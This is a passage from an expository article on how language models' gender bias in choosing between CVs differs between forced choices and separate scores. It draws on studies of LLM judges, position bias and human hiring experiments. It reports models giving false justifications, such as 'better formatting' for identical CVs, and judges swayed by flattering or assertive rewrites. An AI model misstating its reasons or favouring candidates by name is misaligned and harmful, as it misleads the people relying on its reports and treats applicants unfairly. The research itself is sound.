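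Position can also hide a preference. If two candidates are identical except for their names, there is no noise, and being listed first raises a candidate's score more than having a woman's name does, the model will choose the first candidate every time. If each sex is listed first equally often, men and women will then each be chosen exactly half the time, even though the name affects the score.

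### How much of the 56.9% is arithmetic?

Rozado's results allow a rough test of whether the models' choices simply reflected their scores. If they did, the gap of d = 0.09 in the ratings should predict how often the models chose women. The prediction depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate d.

If 0.09 is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, then b/s = 0.09 and women should win Φ(0.09/√2) = 52.5% of the time. If it is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, the √2 is already included, and women should win Φ(0.09) = 53.6% of the time.

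The published figures point to the second version. In a paired test, dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Rozado's t is 16.14 for about 30,800 pairs of CVs, which gives 16.14/√30,800 = 0.092 and matches the reported 0.09. This isn't conclusive, because the two versions of d would be equal if the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5.

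The formula predicts that women would receive 52.5% to 53.6% of selections, which accounts for only 2.5 to 3.6 of the 6.9 percentage points by which they exceeded half. Sampling error can't account for the rest, since even the top of the 95% range for d gives a prediction of only about 54.1%. For the formula to give the observed 56.9%, the name would have to count for 1.9 to 2.7 times as much, relative to the noise, as it did in the ratings.

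A comparison effect would produce this result. But the calculation makes four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: scores are normally distributed, choices are as noisy as ratings, one value of d can represent all 22 models, and both prompts elicit the same judgement.

Noise in the ratings is probably the most important factor. Rozado reports average ratings of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men, so a d of 0.092 implies that the differences between paired ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. Some of that variation may come from rating the CVs in separate sessions, where a model might happen to be stricter with one candidate than the other. A model that reads both CVs together could apply the same standard to both. If this reduced the standard deviation to 0.23 points, the same 0.04-point advantage would be enough for women to be selected 56.9% of the time.

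Pooling the models could have a similar effect. For example, two models might both add 0.04 points for a woman's name, but with paired differences that have a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the first model and 0.6 in the second. Pooling their ratings gives a d of about 0.09, which predicts that women would be chosen 53.7% of the time. But the first model would choose women 65.5% of the time and the second 52.7%, for an average of 59.1%. Single models' ratings showed no significant differences, but this is only weak evidence that none of the 22 models is like the first one.

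The rating scale is another weak point. Katoch and colleagues warn against treating every step on it as equal, because the difference in quality between an 8 and a 9 may not equal that between a 9 and a 10. Averages near the top of the scale make this more of a concern. Rozado's prompt allowed decimals such as 7.5, so rounding may have been less severe than in the whole-number example, but models can still cluster on a few values.

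Finally, only the choice involved a particular job description. In making it, the models also wrote long answers explaining who was better qualified, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the chosen name from each answer. A model might give a woman's name more weight when the prompt describes a particular job, or when it has to argue for a candidate, whether or not the prompt includes a second CV.

A tendency to pick the first CV decides some choices regardless of the name. This slightly lowers the share that arithmetic should predict, so the unexplained part is larger. If d was calculated from pairs of the same CV under two names, differences in quality between the two CVs in each choice would lower the predicted share further, and 53.6% would be too high.

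The predicted preference depends heavily on the size of the gap in ratings. In the Japanese hiring study from the previous section, the average effect was 0.22, which implies that women would win 58.7% of choices between two copies of the same CV. GPT-4o's effect was 0.38, which implies 64.8%. If Rozado's ratings had shown gaps of that size, they alone would have implied a stronger preference than the one in the forced choices.

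A researcher could test this more directly, without relying on the bell curve, by checking which CV in each pair the model had rated higher. The researcher would count ties as half a win for each side, then compare the women's share of wins with the share of women the same model chose. Doing this separately for each model would avoid the pooling problem, and including the job description in both prompts would make the tasks more alike. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce the noise. If the models still chose women much more often than their own scores implied, a comparison effect would be the most likely explanation.

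## Does seeing candidates side by side change the judgement itself?

Seeing two texts side by side does change how language models judge them, at least in models released in 2023 and 2024. Models shown two answers together gave more weight to features such as a confident tone than they did when scoring each answer alone. On some pairs they even preferred the answer they had scored lower separately, which can't be explained by simply picking the higher score. It is much less certain whether a name on a CV also gains weight when candidates are compared side by side.

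### What is left when the merits match

When a model scores Emily's CV alone, it can give her an 8 for her experience, certificate and software skills. When it has to choose between Emily and James, none of these can be the reason, because James has them too. The CVs differ only in where the candidates worked (Emily in logistics, James at a university), the order in which they appear, and the gender suggested by the names. Any reason for the choice has to come from these differences, even if they are irrelevant.

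For this to be a comparison effect, the bonus for a woman's name would have to change once the model sees both CVs. It isn't enough that merit cancels, because merit also cancels when the hospital scores each CV separately and subtracts one score from the other.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, describe a version in which the candidates don't have to be equally qualified. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job might pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, even though Bob has stronger technical skills. But if Alice and Bob spoke equally well, seeing them together might make it easier to tell who suits the job better.

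### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested the idea on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older models. Four open models judged pairs of these answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. The judges judged each pair again, and the researchers counted how often the loser now won. The table gives the averages across the three kinds of rewriting.

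| Judge | Loser won on separate scores | Loser won in pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, the rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. The judges read each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

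The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect on pairwise verdicts (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which suggests that some of the flips may have come simply from having a newer model rewrite the answer. A rewrite in a neutral tone would have been a useful control. But if rewriting improved the answers generally, it should have raised the separate scores too, so this doesn't obviously explain why the formats differed.

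Part of the difference may arise because the two methods count different answers as losers. These judges seldom declare ties in comparisons, so the losers probably included many answers nearly as good as the winners, and a slight influence could reverse those verdicts. Separate scores would often have tied such pairs, leaving mostly clear losers.

A second experiment controls better for quality. Tripathi and colleagues used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed these instructions, which software can check. When both answers followed every instruction, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise verdicts tied in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. The judges leaned towards the assertive, wordy or flattering version.

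The researchers then made the assertive answer worse by making it break one, two or three of the instructions. Without the assertive tone, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. Adding the tone sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of separate scores. This drop is hard to explain as a result of merely turning scores into a choice, because a judge that scored the plain answer higher and picked the answer with the higher score would pick the plain one.

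Tripathi and colleagues also had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, A, B and C, and then rank them again with C replaced by a different answer, D. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on whether A and B came first or last in the prompt. If a model gave each answer a fixed score, replacing C would not change the order of A and B. The figures include any reversals that would have happened by chance if the model had ranked the same three answers twice.

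### Seeing the flaw and choosing it anyway

Jeong and colleagues had earlier compared the formats on 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked impressive but didn't. They also compared them on ordinary answers from MT-Bench, with 1,131 human judgements to check against. The table shows how often the models agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
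|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparison was less accurate than separate scoring on the misleading pairs and more accurate on the ordinary ones. When comparing, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 36% of the misleading pairs right, whereas guessing would get half, so something about the bad answers made it more likely to choose them. Separate scoring removed this bias but did hardly better than guessing.

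Comparing candidates side by side lowers accuracy much less in better models. Of the 319 misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 52 fewer correctly when comparing than when scoring separately, GPT-4 judged 16 fewer, and GPT-4o judged 6 fewer. The difference for GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. If the trend has continued, current models may show little of this effect on answers of this kind, though it might reappear on harder examples.

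To find out what went wrong, Jeong and colleagues prompted a judge model (apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo) to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the bad answer's flaw. In one example in the paper, it wrote that the headline "Spinach It To Win" might seem exaggerated, then chose it over the headline that people preferred.

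In other cases the comparison seems to have hidden the flaw. One instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, its output cited the list's breadth as a strength. Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PREPAIR, in which the model analyses each answer separately before choosing. With PREPAIR, the output included the criticism that the list wasn't a single example, and the model picked the vacuum cleaner.

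The 64 cases suggest that the judge often identified the problem but gave it too little weight, which fits a comparison effect. The figure may overstate how often this happened, because a model that has to list weaknesses for both answers will produce some for each, and two of the paper's authors decided which ones matched the real flaw.

### Do models just avoid ties?

A model could choose between equal candidates for a reason that has little to do with seeing them together. The prompt may require a choice, though it didn't in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues. Or the model may avoid ties even when the prompt allows them. If it rated two answers equally, it would then still have to pick one, and could pick the one with the more confident tone. Castleman and colleagues suspect a similar tendency in hiring and suggest that it comes from training models to answer questions decisively.

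Three other papers can help check how general the habit is. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three newer models compare each answer with an exact copy of it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives tie rates for people using Chatbot Arena, a website where they vote between two models' answers.

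| Judge | What it compared | Separate scores tied | Comparisons tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models (Tripathi and colleagues) | Equally good answers | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| GPT-5 (Landesberg) | Two different answers | 60% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Gondara and colleagues) | An answer and its copy | – | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Gondara and colleagues) | An answer and its copy | – | 99.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Gondara and colleagues) | An answer and its copy | – | 42% |
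| Llama 3.3 70B (Castleman and colleagues) | Equally qualified applicants | – | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Castleman and colleagues) | Equally qualified applicants | – | 37% |
| People (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*) | Two models' answers | – | 11% |

The human figure is the median across pairs of models, and it rises to 21% when the two models are closely matched. GPT-5's 4% therefore looks low, though the human and GPT-5 figures come from different questions and answers.

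In two of these studies, Llama 3.3 70B judged equally matched candidates at very different rates of ties. It called equally good answers a tie 3% of the time in the study by Tripathi and colleagues, but did so 96% of the time for equally qualified applicants for software engineering jobs in the other. So the model doesn't always avoid ties, and its low tie rate on answers is a poor guide to how it treats job applicants. The prompts and materials differed in many ways, and it is hard to say which difference mattered.

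*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a high tie rate can mean that the judge resisted an irrelevant feature when the answers were equal, or that it missed a real difference when they weren't. Llama 3.3 70B did both. It abstained 26% of the time even when one software engineering applicant was better qualified, compared with 4% for GPT-5.

Tie rates also depend on what counts as a tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how well models judge the relevance of search results, includes among its ties any preference that reverses when the two passages swap places. By that definition, tie rates range from about 24% to over 45%.

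### A finer measurement of the same judgement

Perhaps the judge slightly prefers an assertive answer, or a woman's CV, in both formats, but rounding hides the preference in separate scores.

Landesberg's results support this explanation. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. In 3,662 pairs, its separate scores tied even though reference ratings favoured one answer. When it compared those answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Many of the ties therefore hid differences that GPT-5 could detect.

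A longer scale helps less than one might expect. Gondara and colleagues found that on a scale from 0 to 100, three judges used only 33 to 37 values and put between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores on multiples of five. The scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a five-point scale. Across five formats, format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge for less than 1%.

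This makes the tie rate of 85% to 93% in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues less impressive. Both answers had followed every instruction, so both should have scored near the top of the seven-point scale. The researchers calculated averages weighted by the model's probabilities, but two such averages would almost never be equal, so the ties probably refer to whole-number scores. Those scores could have hidden a small preference for assertive answers.

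*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring prompts, found that a model may change a CV's score without changing its decision on whether to shortlist the candidate. Comparing only the yes-or-no decisions can therefore miss differences in the scores.

But finer measurement should mainly break ties. It wouldn't normally turn right answers into wrong ones, but comparison did that on the misleading pairs. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores on those pairs, so little was lost to rounding, and separate scoring still did better than comparison. They also tried weighted scores on 358 less tricky pairs with no ties allowed. GPT-4 got 89% right with separate scores and 96% by comparing, and GPT-4o got 90% and 94%. Precision doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, whether comparison does better or worse.

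Pairwise comparison is also not always more precise than separate scoring. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* found that scoring texts separately, using probability-weighted scores, tended to work better than comparing them in pairs for placing texts on a scale.

### Scoring two candidates together

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time, with a name swap at every step.

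| What the model sees | What it has to do | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| One CV | Score it | – |
| Two CVs | Score each one | Seeing the candidates together |
| Two CVs | Choose one or declare a tie | The request to choose |
| Two CVs | Choose one | The loss of the tie |

If a woman's name adds 0.04 points to a CV's score when the model scores it alone and 0.10 points when the model scores two CVs together, then seeing the other candidate has changed the judgement. If the name adds 0.04 points in both cases and the preference grows only when the model has to choose, the cause is either the request to choose or the fact that the model can no longer rate the candidates equally.

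The researcher would have to compare the gaps in points, not in standard deviations. If reading both CVs together makes the scores less noisy, Cohen's d would rise even if the name's effect in points stayed the same.

The wording would also have to stay as similar as possible. When Yagubyan gave two older models a second comparison prompt with the same meaning as the first, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. Wording could therefore explain part of a difference between a scoring prompt and a choosing prompt.

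The nearest existing test, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), had eight models grade answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5, either one at a time or two together. The two-answer prompt asked for a grade for each answer, allowed ties and did not ask which was better. The preferences inferred from the grades matched the human verdict much more often when the models saw both answers. Agreement rose from 42% to 59% for GPT-4.1, and the gains across models ranged from 10 to 18 percentage points. Adding three graded examples to the one-answer prompt barely helped.

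So seeing a second answer can change the grades even when the model isn't asked to choose between them. But the human graders had also seen both answers together, so some of the improvement may come from giving the models the same task as the people. *MENLO* also measures accuracy rather than bias, and a second answer could help a model notice a grammatical mistake without making it pay more attention to a name.

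In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six models rated the same answer from 1 to 5, with and without comments from six other people on the same question. The comments changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every model, which suggests that comparing candidates may not affect all models in the same way either. The analogy is only partial, because a comment may contain information about whether the answer is true, while James's CV contains no information about whether Emily can run a payroll.

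Other systems already score candidates together, but they do so to get more varied scores. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviews other AI models to decide which ones should work together. When scored separately, all ten candidates in one pool got 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The system therefore shows the interviewer all the transcripts at once and tells it to differentiate between candidates, giving identical scores only if it can't find a real difference in quality. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to produce scores for training a model to interpret emotions in videos.

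These prompts both show the candidates together and require different scores, so we can't tell which of the two affects the judgement, and neither paper tests for bias. An employer who used this method to separate candidates who had all scored 8 might get something close to a forced choice, even though the output would look like ordinary scores.

### From answers to applicants

The size of the effect on texts is a poor guide to its size in hiring, because tone and names are different kinds of cue. Tone runs through a whole answer, and readers may reasonably take confidence or detail as a sign of quality. A name is a few characters at the top of a CV, and a model may have learned in training to disregard it or correct for it. The misleading answers in Jeong and colleagues' experiment were also deliberately designed to fool a judge, unlike a first name.

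Some of the same behaviour appears with CVs. Castleman and colleagues read models' explanations for choosing between equally qualified applicants. Some included a statement that the qualifications were equal, followed by a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had similar formatting. This is roughly what one would expect when a model has to justify a choice without a good reason for it.

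Models also generally abstained less often when an award or a professional association stated the applicant's race or sex than when only a name hinted at it. With these explicit cues, they wrongly preferred white men over equally qualified applicants in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. So irrelevant differences affected the choices. But Castleman and colleagues didn't collect separate scores for the same résumés, and a small, constant bonus could produce the same pattern.

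The studies that used both formats don't settle the question. A comparison effect could account for the unexplained part of Rozado's result and for Lukk's reversal, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference between the formats in hiring. A comparison effect for names is plausible on this evidence, but it may be small, and its direction may depend on the model.

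## Are people also more biased when they compare candidates?

People are not always more biased when they compare candidates. In the best-known experiment, they relied on past performance when they saw a man and a woman together, and more on gender stereotypes when they saw one person at a time. But one candidate in each pair had a better score. When people have to choose between equally good candidates, they often follow stereotypes.

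This may be why comparing candidates seems to reduce bias in people but increase it in models. The explanation is plausible, but existing experiments test only parts of it.

### A dictionary with a torn cover

In joint evaluation, people see the options side by side, while in separate evaluation each person sees only one. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) used both methods with 116 students, who imagined they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary.

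| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Students who saw both dictionaries would pay more for B than for A. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. The evidence for that second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing both dictionaries and seeing one was highly significant.

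Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover, while a student who sees both learns that B has twice as many entries. In general, when a choice involves a trade-off, joint evaluation shifts weight from the attribute that is easy to judge alone to the one that is hard to judge alone.

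Hsee found the same pattern with job candidates. Another 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer who had to use a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, while the other had a 3.0 average and had written 70. The students had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the program counts meant. They offered more to the candidate with better grades in separate evaluation, but somewhat more to the one with more experience in joint evaluation.

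Gender could work like the torn cover. An employer who believes that men are better at maths can apply that belief to a single candidate, while a test score may mean little without another to compare it with. Comparing candidates should then shift weight from the stereotype to the score. But the hypothesis is about trade-offs, and Emily's and James's CVs are equally strong, so it doesn't predict how their names will affect the employer's choice.

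Joint evaluation isn't automatically better, either. Someone comparing dictionaries might pay extra for 10,000 entries they will never look up. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the reversals don't show whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

### Hiring for a maths task

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) tested whether comparing candidates affects gender bias in hiring, in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*. A later version appeared in *Management Science* in 2016.

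First, 80 students added up sets of two-digit numbers and 100 did word-search puzzles, in two rounds. The average first-round score was 10 on both tasks. Other participants then acted as employers. Each employer saw one student's gender and first-round score, and chose either that student or a random one from the pool. Employers earned a dollar for each correct answer the chosen student had given in the second round, so they had a reason to pick the best performer.

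In separate evaluation, employers saw one student with a score of 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, they saw a man and a woman, one with a 9 and the other with a 10. First-round scores strongly predicted second-round scores, but gender did not. The table shows how often employers chose each of two students on the maths task.

| Student | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
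| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers in separate evaluation chose the student with the below-average score, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation.

Some of this drop could come from having three options instead of two. Luce's rule gives a rough idea of how much. In separate evaluation, the man's odds against a random student were 65/35, or 1.86, and the woman's were 44/56, or 0.79. If employers had kept those preferences when they saw both students, the man would have won 1.86/(1.86 + 0.79 + 1) = 51% of the time and the woman 22%. In fact, the man won 3% of the time and the woman 57%. There were only about 25 employers for each combination in separate evaluation, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the extra option alone. The employers seem to have judged the students differently when they saw them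 together, and this comparison effect worked against the stereotype.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may think more carefully when they compare, and a woman who outscores a man is also evidence against the stereotype. Evaluability seems to explain less here than it did with the dictionaries, because every employer knew the average was 10. Even an employer who saw only the man could tell that his 9 was below average.

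Comparing candidates clearly made employers pay more attention to scores, but it is less certain that it also weakened the gender stereotype. In joint evaluation, the higher score raised a student's chance of selection by 46 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 10 points in separate evaluation. Fitting the stereotype for the task raised it by 17 points in separate evaluation and 1 point in joint evaluation. This drop was only marginally significant, and it was not significant once the analysis also allowed the effect of performance to differ between the two kinds of evaluation.

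Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a summary of the study, advises employers to evaluate candidates in groups instead of one by one. That is reasonable advice when the candidates differ measurably. But none of the pairs in the experiment had equal scores, so it can't show how employers would choose between a man and a woman who both scored 10.

### What the meta-analysis measured

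Bai and colleagues based their role-assignment task on the idea that comparisons bring out implicit bias. One source they cite for this idea is a large meta-analysis by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*.

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when "men" shares a key with "science" than when "women" does, their score indicates a stronger association between men and science. Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants to see how well these scores predict behaviour towards members of different groups.

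| How the study measured behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| A relative rating of the two groups | 0.151 | 24 |
| The difference between two measures, one for each group | 0.133 | 58 |
| Behaviour towards the stigmatised group only | 0.085 | 202 |
| Behaviour towards the other group only | 0.051 | 93 |

The IAT predicts relative behaviour better, as Bai and colleagues claim, but this doesn't mean that people are more biased when they compare. A correlation shows whether people with higher IAT scores discriminate more than other people, not how much people discriminate on average. If comparing candidates made every employer favour men by an extra 10 percentage points, average bias would rise and the correlation would stay the same.

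"Relative" also has a broader meaning here than in a forced choice. Kurdi and colleagues give the example of the difference between donations to a white student group and a Black one, which a researcher can calculate even if nobody considered the two groups together. By the same definition, the difference between Emily's and James's individual scores would count as a relative measure.

The IAT compares two groups, which may be why it correlates more strongly with relative behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues mention this possibility. The correlations are also small. A correlation of 0.151 accounts for about 2.3% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.085 for about 0.7%.

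A later result makes the general rule look less secure by showing that relative measures aren't always more informative. In a sample of over 100,000, Axt, Buttrick and Feng found in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* that a version of the IAT covering only one group predicted outcomes better than the standard IAT. This finding concerns the format of the test, not of the decision.

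### When two candidates are equally good

Bohnet's experiment had no ties, but other hiring experiments have them. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) had 240 people each make nine hiring decisions between two candidates. Participants earned a bonus if they hired the candidate who had done better on a logic task. Each short CV gave the candidate's gender and any certificate for scoring in the top 30% on a general knowledge or word-search task. The researchers presented the same qualifications again with the genders reversed, which is equivalent to a name swap.

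| Qualifications | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical | Man hired 57% of the time |
| One certificate each, for different tasks | Man hired about 58% of the time |
| One candidate has a certificate, the other has none | Better-qualified candidate hired 75% to 85% of the time, with no significant gender gap |

The women had not done worse on the logic task, so the preference for men rested on a mistaken belief. That preference was almost exactly as large as the preference for women that Rozado found in models choosing between matched CVs. The bias disappeared when one candidate was clearly better qualified. But Barron and colleagues didn't also have candidates evaluated separately, so the experiment can't show whether comparison increased the bias between equal candidates.

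About 13% of the employers favoured women when the qualifications were identical, but even this group tended to hire the man when the two candidates had different certificates. Barron and colleagues think some people avoid obvious discrimination but give in to a stereotype when the certificates could also explain the choice. If models behave similarly, a test with two copies of the same CV could give a different result from one with two different CVs of equal quality, like Emily's and James's.

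In *Breaking ties*, Chan, Rai and Wang studied what happens when people cannot rank groups as equal. In May 2024, participants in the United States ranked men and women with and without a college degree, four groups in all, by how well they expected each group to do on short tasks. One set of participants could rank groups as equal. Another set acted as employers and had to rank the groups without ties, and the group they ranked first was the most likely to supply their worker. The table covers men and women with degrees, whose actual performance did not differ significantly.

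| Task | Gap in first places, ties allowed | Gap in first places, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 13 points in favour of women | 32 points in favour of women |
| Maths | 11 points in favour of men | 19 points in favour of men |

When ties were allowed, most participants ranked the two groups as equal. If they had broken those ties at random when forced to choose, the gaps would have stayed about the same. Instead the gaps grew, clearly for the verbal task but with only marginal significance for maths (p = 0.055). Chan and colleagues conclude that people break ties in line with stereotypes.

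Both sets of participants saw all four groups together, so seeing them side by side can't explain the larger gaps. The likely cause is losing the option of a tie, although the two sets also earned their bonuses differently. An employer's bonus depended on one worker's answer, while the other participants had to get the whole ranking right. All of them were judging groups, and they might treat two individual applicants differently.

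### Does the gap in merit explain the difference?

These results suggest that comparing candidates may draw attention to merit when one is visibly better, but give irrelevant cues more influence when the candidates are nearly equal. This could reconcile the evidence, since comparison would then reduce bias in Bohnet's study, where the students' scores differed, and increase it in Rozado's, where the CVs were matched.

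Selection arithmetic alone predicts part of this. Suppose, as before, that a woman's name adds 0.1 points to a score and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Suppose also that one CV is better than the other, and that we average the results over both ways of assigning the names.

| Gap in merit between the CVs | Women chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| 0.1 points | 71.1% |
| 0.3 points | 53.8% |
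| 0.5 points | 50.1% |

The bonus is the same in every row, but it rarely changes the outcome once the gap in merit is several times larger than the bonus. The pattern that Barron and colleagues found could therefore arise even if comparison did not affect anyone's judgement. Bohnet's reversal is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that comparison can change how people weigh merit and gender.

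Three results suggest that the size of the merit gap isn't the whole explanation.

Bohnet's candidates were close too. A one-point difference was about a third of a standard deviation on the maths task, and the researchers chose scores near the average because they expected gender to matter most in close calls. It may have helped that employers saw merit as a single number they knew to be relevant. A similar gap in quality might be less obvious between two CVs.

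Second, a visible difference in merit doesn't always help. Comparing two answers made older models less accurate when the worse one was designed to look impressive.

Third, people don't always use gender to settle a close call. In a control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues showed employers an average student's second-round score, which would determine the employers' pay. Employers then chose men and women over a random student about equally often (35% and 41% for maths, 55% and 56% for the verbal task). They apparently used gender to guess future performance, and didn't need it once they knew the result. A model's preference for women's names may not come from guessing performance, in which case better information about the candidates might not remove it.

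A proper test would use both formats on the same candidates and vary the gap in merit from none to obvious. For people, the simplest version would repeat Bohnet's experiment with some pairs in which the man and the woman both scored 10. For models, the test would swap the candidates' names at each level of merit and allow no ties in the choices.

If choices between equal candidates showed no more bias than separate judgements implied, comparison would not be amplifying the effect of a candidate's name or gender. If name or gender still had more influence in comparisons than in separate judgements when one candidate was plainly better, the idea that visible merit protects against bias would be wrong.

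## How do the order and number of candidates affect the result?

In a forced choice, a candidate's position in the prompt often matters more than their sex. Older models usually favoured whoever came first, although they could favour a later position when the candidates were weaker. Scoring each candidate separately avoids this problem.

Position bias can hide a model's preference for women or men, or create a gap between them when the model has no such preference. Researchers know much less about the effect of the number of candidates. An irrelevant extra candidate can change which of two others wins, but few experiments have lengthened a list while keeping the original candidates the same.

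### First place and the letter A

Rozado found that the 22 models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt in 63.5% of decisions. The effect size (Cohen's h) is 0.55, about twice the effect of a woman's name in the same decisions. The preference was significant in 21 models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second candidate. Rozado paired the CVs at random, so the better one was no more likely to come first.

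A label can have a similar effect, as with the slight preference for "Candidate A" (52.3%) described earlier. That test alternated which label came first, so position can't explain the preference. Many prompts label the first candidate A, which combines the two biases. Rozado suggests testing labels that don't imply an order.

### Strong candidates first, weak candidates last

Which position a model favours can depend on how good the candidates are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write CVs for four occupations at four levels of quality. Three models then chose between two CVs from the same level. They saw each pair in both orders, with either two women's names or two men's. The table shows how often they chose the first candidate.

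| Model | Best CVs | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

The same shift appeared when the models chose paint colours for a child's room, a task that involved no names. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model that took only the colour test, picked the first colour 91% of the time when choosing among the best colours and 2% of the time when choosing among the worst.

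Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a baseline learned in training, which would help the first option if it is above the baseline and hurt it if it is below. This would fit Rozado's results, where the CVs scored about 8.6 out of 10 on average and the models mostly favoured the one listed first.

The position effects in the table are probably stronger than an employer would see. The researchers deliberately chose pairs of CVs in which the model didn't consistently rank one above the other, and position has the most influence in such pairs. Each figure is also based on only four pairs of CVs, one per occupation.

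With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the one in the middle:

| Quality of the CVs | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Good | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Mediocre | 2% | 92% | 6% |
| Weak | 3% | 82% | 15% |

In pairs, GPT-4o-mini had seemed to favour the last candidate at the three lower quality levels. In the longer list, it favoured the second candidate, who is also the last in a pair. A test with pairs therefore can't show who would benefit in a longer list. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed baseline doesn't explain a preference for the middle. The other two models mostly shifted towards favouring the last candidate as quality fell.

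### How position hides a preference

Yin and colleagues also had the models choose between a woman and a man. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose the woman.

| Quality of the CVs | Woman listed first | Woman listed second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| Good | 41% | 94% | 67% |
| Mediocre | 9% | 100% | 54% |
| Weak | 0% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini chose the second candidate every time when the CVs were weak. An auditor who tested only weak CVs would therefore find that it selected men and women equally often, but couldn't tell whether it preferred women. With good CVs, position didn't determine every choice, and the model clearly preferred women.

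A calculation shows how this happens. In the earlier example, a woman's name added 0.1 points to a score and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so Emily won 76% of choices against James. Suppose that being listed first now adds 0.3 points:

- When Emily comes first, she wins Φ((0.1 + 0.3)/0.141) = 99.8% of the time.
- When she comes second, she wins Φ((0.1 − 0.3)/0.141) = 7.9% of the time.

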